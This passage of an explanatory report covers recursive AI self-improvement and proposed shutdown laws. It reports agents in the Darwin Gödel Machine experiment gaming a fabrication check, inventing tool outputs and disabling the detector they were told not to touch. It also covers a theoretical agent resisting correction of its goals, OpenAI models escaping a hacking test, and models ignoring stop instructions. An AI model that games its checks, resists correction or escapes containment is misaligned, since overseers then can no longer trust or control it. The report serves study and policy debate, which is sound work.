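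4. Combine this with step 1. T now proves "if T proves L, then S", which is L.
5. So T really has proved L, and can confirm that it has. By L, it follows that S.

Let S be "deleting every customer's account is safe". If A could trust T about that sentence, T would prove it. An agent with blanket trust in its own logic could therefore prove anything, including that 0 = 1. If T is consistent, A can't have that trust, and it can't approve B in this way.

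One way around this is to give B a weaker logic. A system T₃ can include an axiom that everything T₂ proves is true, and T₂ can include the same axiom about T₁. An agent using T₃ can then approve a successor that uses T₂. But *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that every generation then reasons with a weaker theory than the one before. This defeats the purpose of self-improvement, and in this example no weaker theories remain after a few successors.

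Adding a notion of truth to T doesn't help either, according to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). If the notion applies to the enlarged system, it produces a contradiction, and if it applies only to the original system, the enlarged one still can't verify its own soundness.

An agent could also trust its future self without a reason. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the problem with this the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Each day it reasons that it will press the button tomorrow, so it never presses the button. The paper says that positive results so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as ones that accept any outcome above a threshold.

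Other researchers require less than certainty. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work on systems that assign probabilities to their own conclusions as a partial way around the obstacle, and proposes only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the obstacle, and offers two that avoid it.

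The simplest engineering solution may be the small proof checker described earlier. If B has to submit each proof to it, nobody needs a general theorem about B's reasoning. Checking each proof is slower, and it covers only actions that pass through the checker. Language models don't act on proofs, so the obstacle doesn't prevent companies from building their successors, but it does mean a company can't expect a model to certify the next one with complete certainty.

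### Would the agent want to change its goals?

A gate matters less if the agent has no reason to make harmful changes. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) found that whether a rational agent protects its goals depends on how it values the future. Omohundro had thought that it would protect them. In the paper's example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and is rewarded for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives every situation the highest score, 1.

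Suppose it now wins 60% of its games, and would win 5% after the change because it would no longer care which moves it made. Three types of agent value the change differently:

| Type of agent | Judges the future by | Expects later moves to come from | Value per game without the change | Value per game with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Either version (the result is the same) | 0.60 | 1.00 |
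| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present self | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its changed self | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Only the realistic agent reliably declines the change. The hedonistic agent makes it, and in the worst case then cares only about surviving to keep receiving its score. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the change, so it might damage itself by accident.

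Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that any change a perfectly realistic agent makes to itself leaves it acting as well by its original goal as before. An earlier result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) assumed that the agent modifies itself only when it strictly gains by doing so, but the 2016 theorem holds even if the agent chooses at random between equally good options. Designers therefore don't have to penalise self-modification. This helps because a blanket penalty would also discourage harmless changes, such as faster code.

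The theorem implies that if the designers got the original goal wrong, the realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it, for the same reason that it leaves the goal alone. An agent designed to learn its goal from people may rewrite itself so that it stops learning. Protection against bad self-modification therefore conflicts with the corrigibility that utility indifference and similar methods try to provide. The theorem also does not rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports false wins, because this changes what the agent observes rather than what it values.

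### Testing instead of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself, but tests each change instead of requiring a proof that it helps. It begins with one coding agent, built around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring high scorers with few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its failures, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

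After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench problems it was given, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were sensible, such as replacing single lines instead of whole files, or making several attempts and choosing the best. In a comparison run where the original agent made all the edits, progress soon slowed, so the modified agents seem to have become better at making improvements.

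The gains partly carried over to other settings. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19% for the original. But the agent evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%, so some of its improvement was specific to Polyglot.

The experiment limited self-improvement to specified types of change. The agents could edit their own Python code, but not the model's weights or the program that chose parents and kept the archive. Everything ran in sandboxes with strict time limits, and the archive recorded every change.

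The agents still gamed a measure meant to stop them from fabricating tool results. Some had made up output from tools they never used. One had written a false log of tests passing, then later read the log as evidence that its code worked. The researchers introduced a score for avoiding such fabrications. One agent reached 1.67 out of 2 through honest improvements. Another scored a perfect 2 after two modifications by disabling the detection of fabrications, which the researchers had told it not to change.

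Sakana AI's own account, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, credits the archive with exposing the cheating quickly. The scoring program was hidden from the agents, and Zhang and colleagues found more cheating when it was visible. But the program relied on evidence produced by the agents' own code, which they could edit. The list of protected parts therefore has to include the test and everything it reads. The researchers suggest an unmodifiable part that could evaluate and halt the rest.

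### When every test score rises

A series of updates can go wrong even when each one is tested honestly. Moser and colleagues show that a perfect gate, the check that decides which updates to accept, is possible again if it considers a fixed number of candidates and tests each for a fixed time. The self-referring update then fails because it can't finish running the gate inside itself before its own test time runs out. But the gate guarantees improvement only on the timed test.

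Suppose an agent can solve ten tasks correctly, all too slowly for the test's time limit. Each update makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another:

| Updates accepted | Score on the timed test | Tasks it can really solve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

Every update meets the gate's standard without any cheating, yet the agent ends up half as capable. Occasionally repeating the test with a much longer time limit would reveal the loss at once. A safety property that the test doesn't measure could be lost in the same way.

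Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's test score is also a poor guide to how good it will be at improving itself. Their system, presented in 2026, evaluates an agent by how well its descendants perform. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another system, Live-SWE-Agent, that rewrites its tools while working on a problem. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent go further and make the modification procedure editable. This may produce better agents, but it also allows changes to a part that the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed.

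By November 2026 the results were considerably stronger. 虎嗅网's survey *递归自我改进* (2026) reports that the AIDE² system ran by itself for eight days and found seven improvements. Another system, ELITE, raised its score on the harder SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 85.6% without changing the underlying model. In the Self-Rewriting experiment, a model with 27 billion weights edited them directly. It gained 6.6 percentage points on unfamiliar maths problems and improved for eight rounds in a row. Smaller models gained nothing or got worse.

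The survey concludes that full recursive self-improvement doesn't yet exist. One reason is the cost of checking. In one study the survey cites, checking made up between 74.8% and 93.6% of the cost of self-improvement, so a company in a hurry could save most of its budget by doing less of it.

### AI that builds the next AI

The largest changes happen inside AI companies, where no single program rewrites itself. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines rather than their value. In a survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them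 produce about four times as much, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Claude also does some of the research. In a standard exercise, a model must speed up the code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. In another project, agents studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision, while two researchers had closed 23% in a week. People chose the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

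AI models are less advanced at judging what to do next. Anthropic asked models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path. The best model beat the human choice 64% of the time. When the researcher's choice had been good, models did better only about 20% of the time. *Technical primer*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 30 November 2026, similarly reports that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. At Google, AI writes over 75% of production code, but only 11.9% of proposed changes went through with little human interaction, according to 虎嗅网.

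According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that research must have sped up by more than that, since AI assistance doesn't directly provide more chips. At the growth rates used earlier (5-fold a year for compute and 3-fold for methods), doubling the overall rate of progress would require methods to improve about three and a half times as fast.

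A rule that no system may modify itself would restrict almost nothing when one copy of Claude writes the training code, another reviews it, and a person approves it, because the result is a new model. The restriction has to govern the whole process: which changes AI may make without review, who can alter the tests a new model must pass, and who decides to train it.

Anthropic calls human code review a new bottleneck. If engineers add eight times as much code and spend the same hours reviewing it, each line gets an eighth of the attention. The company has added an automatic reviewer, which is also Claude, and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. That is useful, but a model can most easily predict what a reviewer will approve when the reviewer comes from the same model family. In the experiments on protecting other models, models also inflated one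 another's scores.

Anthropic worries that rare misbehaviour in today's models could compound as those models build their successors. Suppose a fault appears in one task in 10,000, and each generation makes it 50% more common. After ten generations it would appear in about one task in 170. Nobody knows whether real faults grow this way, and careful work on each generation could make them rarer instead. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) notes that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are working towards self-improving AI even as they warn about it.

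For an ordinary customer, the limit on resources partly restricts self-modification. Four rented chips can't train a frontier model, so the billing agent can't build a full successor however it interprets its rules. But agents inside a leading laboratory may have access to a large cluster because their job is to train models. The best point for human approval there is probably the start of each big training run, because such runs are few enough for people to consider each one properly, even when nobody can read all the code. Approval at that point wouldn't cover a system like ELITE, though, which gained more than 25 percentage points without retraining the model.

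## Who may order a shutdown or limit self-improvement?

AI companies can choose whether to build a fast off-switch and whether to have people approve each large training run. In early December 2026, governments had few legal powers to require either, though legislators in Washington, Sacramento and London had proposed much stronger ones.

### The powers that already exist

SB 53, California's main law on powerful AI models, gives nobody the power to order a shutdown. The law, which the legislature passed in 2025, requires developers to publish safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert an authority within 24 hours. They must also report on catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek civil penalties.

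Even the reporting rules have gaps. It is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, was serious enough to require a report, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from companies' voluntary disclosures. SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so it may not cover most of the Claude models released in 2026.

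The federal government forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable and Mythos models with a June order, but it had to rely on export controls, which were meant for something else.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act leaves the decision to stop a high-risk AI system to whoever oversees it. Such systems include software that screens job applicants or helps to run a water supply, and their makers must provide a stop button or similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". The billing company's agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

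Article 93 of the same law gives the European Commission a more direct power to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it from the European market. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses. Its enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The most detailed federal proposal for a shutdown power is H.R. 9917, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it has not become law. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to write rules requiring large AI companies to keep the ability to:

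- stop a model's inference
- end users' access to it
- suspend an account, user or pattern of use that risks a serious incident or breaks the law or the terms of service
- shut the system down.

The bill also lists milder measures, such as slowing a model, giving it fewer chips, disabling one of its abilities, or moving a customer to a backup or an earlier version. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the act would establish this graduated response. However, under the bill, the department must consider requiring these measures and consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but it could decide not to require them.

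The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, acting through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Homeland Security Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred, and the order would have to be proportionate to it. The company would have to preserve the weights and activity records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would then verify the company's compliance and report to Congress.

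A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary, who had issued the order, to reconsider it, but would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so each day of defiance could cost it two weeks' revenue. But above

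$20 million × 365 = $7.3 billion a year,

the maximum fine is less than a day's revenue. The largest companies might find it cheaper to pay, although the attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order.

The reporting deadline seems a more serious weakness. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. OpenAI's models were loose on the internet for only four days in July, so the Secretary could easily learn about a similar emergency after it was over.

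### Which companies and models would it cover?

The bill would apply only to a company that operates a sufficiently expensive AI model or a system that includes one, offers that technology to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A start-up that released its first model in March 2027 and earned $2 billion by December would have no obligations until January 2028.

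A model is expensive enough if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. Suppose, for illustration, that renting a chip costs $2 an hour and that it averages 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The threshold is then

($100 million / $2) × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Some of the best models of 2026 may have used less than $100 million of computing in their final training runs. More would qualify if earlier experiments counted toward the total, but the phrase "developed utilizing" doesn't make clear whether they do. If computing became 30% cheaper each year, $100 million would buy 2.9 times as much after three years, so the threshold would exclude increasingly capable models. The department could correct this when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do every year, taking into account models' abilities and the cost to small businesses.

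### Incidents that might not count

A covered incident can take four forms:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- a system's concealment of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

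None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system or provoking it to misbehave in order to find its faults. The exception is sensible, since companies might stop running tests such as Palisade's if every alarming result could lead to a government order.

OpenAI's models were taking a hacking test when they broke into Hugging Face, an incident that Lieu's office says the bill addresses. OpenAI could argue that the bill's exception for red-teaming and "other structured testing" covers the break-in. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which these models had left. The second argument is better, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and officials shouldn't have to settle the point during an emergency. Congress could limit the exception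 to events that stay inside the test environment. The gap may exist because the version on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

Lieu's office also cites the hacking abilities of Fable and Mythos. The bill wouldn't let the Secretary act against a model merely because it could do harm, since an emergency order requires an incident that has already happened. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, supports the bill as a way to act against a deployed system that "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Under the bill, a credible risk would trigger the graduated measures that companies might have to prepare, but not an emergency order.

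In other respects the definition may be too broad, because only one of the four forms requires harm. Suppose users tell a popular model to stop 100,000 times a day, and it carries on 1.4% of the time, the average failure rate on real developers' sessions in ShutdownMod. If each failure counted as interference with a shutdown instruction, the company would have to report 1,400 incidents a day. The department would need to distinguish an agent that finishes one more edit from one that disables its off-switch.

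### Models used only inside a laboratory

The bill would not cover a company that built a powerful model and never offered it to anyone else. The company could have 10,000 copies of the model working on a successor, with no legal duty to be able to stop them.

OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models, but it is unclear whether their duties under the bill would extend to unreleased ones. The requirement to stop a covered technology "of such covered entity" could apply to every sufficiently expensive model a qualifying company owns. However, a company qualifies because of technology it offers to others, so its lawyers could argue that the duties apply only to that technology. OpenAI's breaches in July and September mainly involved models it hadn't released, so a clause covering internal models would be one of the most useful additions to the bill.

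### California after the veto

California's SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a large model, to have a way to shut down its training and every copy they controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

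Newsom returned to the idea after the incidents of summer 2026. He issued Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September to speed up independent oversight and prepare for a kill switch. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) named four advisers: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Goldman said the order addressed "whether a model can be reliably shut down".

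The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends state safety standards, independent testing from training to release, and authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) explains that the state would use the shutdown power when a company refused to contain its own system.

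Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut them down. H.R. 9917 requires them to have this ability but not to test it regularly. Testing matters because a shutdown mechanism can fail, as OpenAI's automatic stop did in September.

The report proposes shortening the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. It also suggests that state officials could assign auditors to AI companies, instead of letting the companies hire their own. Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure" to keep good relationships with the companies they assess.

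Bauer-Kahan turned many of these recommendations into a bill, AB 1, on 7 December. Developers would have 24 hours to report a critical incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. They would have to assess catastrophic risks before using a model internally as well as before releasing it. Evaluators chosen by the state would work inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. The Office of Emergency Services could suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

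AB 1 therefore covers the laboratory models that H.R. 9917 might miss. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *RTFB* that AB 1 lowers the frontier-model threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the figure in SB 53, and treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. The lower threshold partly addresses Newsom's earlier complaint about smaller models.

### Capping the use of AI to build AI

The November report also recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the Governor of California's office describes as a model designing its own successor "without human input". A company could easily avoid a legal cap with that definition by having an employee approve the AI's work. The report's call for companies to disclose the compute they use to automate AI development avoids this problem, because chips can be counted whether or not people approve the work.

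SB 27, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December, would let California's Office of Emergency Services limit the compute companies use for frontier research, require a minimum share for safety, and delay the internal use of a new model to automate research. Companies would publish monthly reports showing how they divide their compute between research, customers and reducing risks, and independent verifiers would check the figures. The bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories, and the office would adjust the caps every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

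A limit on research compute would cover small experiments and systems like ELITE, which approval of each large training run would not. But a cap set as a share of a company's compute grows with the company. With a 40% cap, a laboratory that has 100,000 chips can use 40,000 for research. If it buys another 100,000, it can use 80,000. A company with many customers could also do more research than a rival with few.

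The state could lower the percentage every quarter or set an absolute limit instead. Mowshowitz says the bill could also allow limits on the speed and overall level of capability gains. He endorses it because he thinks recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, and says he would have thought such a bill too risky a year earlier. AI company staff have reacted surprisingly favourably. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports both AB 1 and SB 27, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hopes Google will too. Another commentator, Roon, likes AB 1 but worries about caps based on shares of compute.

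Verifiers would have to decide what counts as research, which is difficult because the same model may fix a customer's billing program and write Anthropic's training code on the same chips. Becker accepts such difficulties because he thinks capabilities could grow too fast for people to control. "We have to be able to cap that, to throttle it back," he said in Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026).

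Other proposals go further, including SB 11, which would impose an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A permanent ban gives officials less discretion than an adjustable cap, but it has to define superintelligence correctly from the start. Too broad a definition would outlaw useful systems, while too narrow a definition could leave a dangerous system legal until Congress amends the law.

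### Britain's refusal

In late summer 2026, British legislators from both houses proposed a more limited power, which would let the government switch off an AI model in an emergency. *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (Lloyd, 2026) describes this as a "last-resort power". On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient and which incidents companies had to report (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

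The government rejected the shutdown power a week later. The Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models there would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes a BBC report that the rejection made the legislation unlikely to pass, though Parliament could still consider it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that cutting off access would do little to protect people in Britain if American companies built superintelligence.

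This is a good argument against relying on a British switch to prevent a global catastrophe, but it is less persuasive for smaller emergencies. If a faulty model were giving British hospitals dangerous instructions, blocking it in Britain would protect those hospitals even if it kept running in Ohio.

Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports the objection that a kill switch would not be enough, because British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology.

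The government chose to prepare for incidents instead. On 12 October, Narayan announced a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents and said the government would consider how its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). He called on countries to agree that people must always keep control (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Such an agreement would address the Cabinet Office's objection about models elsewhere, but someone would still need the power to enforce it.

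### An official, a judge or the company?

The American proposals differ most over who would make the decision and how much evidence they would need.

| Proposal | Who decides | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident |
| November report in California | State officials | An emergency, with a company that refuses to act |
| SB 27 | California's emergency services office | No incident, because the office sets limits in advance |
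| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, through a permanent ban | No incident |
| Anthropic's draft | A court | Proof of an imminent catastrophic risk |

In October, Politico published a confidential copy of Anthropic's draft bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

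The case for involving a court is that officials might abuse the power. An administration could use a minor incident as an excuse to punish a company it disliked, or threaten a shutdown to win an unrelated dispute. The AI Kill Switch Act would make this easier by including concealed "intentions", which are hard to prove or disprove. It would also exempt companies' confidential submissions from freedom-of-information releases, so the public might see little of the evidence. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

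Supporters of the act can point to its requirements for proportionate orders, reports to Congress and judicial review. They also argue that the government will act even without a proper procedure, as it did with export controls in June. Lieu wants "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue models. The argument about procedure is a strong reply, because the government would still have some power to intervene if the law stayed as it is.

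Waiting for a judge could be dangerous, though. In the earlier example of an agent that doubles its copies every six hours, one copy would become 256 during a two-day hearing. "Imminent" is also a difficult standard to apply to a gradual loss of control, because once the danger is obviously imminent, there may be little time to prevent it.

Mistaken orders would also harm customers who depend on the model. Backups and milder measures would reduce the damage, which is a good reason to make the graduated framework compulsory. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues that reliable controls would also help companies win customers and move faster. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he said. That may be true of controls the company operates, but customers may be less comfortable with controls that a politician can use.

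Congress could let the Secretary stop a system immediately but make the order expire after, say, 72 hours unless a judge saw strong evidence that the system was dangerous and extended it. This would allow a fast response while limiting abuse. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for orders. A company should also be able to get a wrongful order lifted quickly.

None of these procedures would give American officials much control over foreign developers or published weights. A Chinese company could ignore an order, and an American developer couldn't carry one out on copies it doesn't run. But the Cabinet Office's objection is weaker in the United States than in Britain, because many of the leading developers are American. An American shutdown law couldn't stop every system, but it could have helped with OpenAI's two breaches, because the company could still halt the models.

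Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute survey in which 86% of voters favoured requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. Supporting that requirement doesn't settle who should control the shutdown, and voters who trust the current administration with it may not trust the next one.

Congress and California may also conflict. A discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would, for three years after enactment, override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Newsweek, so it could block parts of AB 1 and SB 27. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December. Unless Congress passes the AI Kill Switch Act first, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. California's legislative session begins in earnest the next day, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce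 2027 AI safety bills*. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with legislators on "real shutdown authority".
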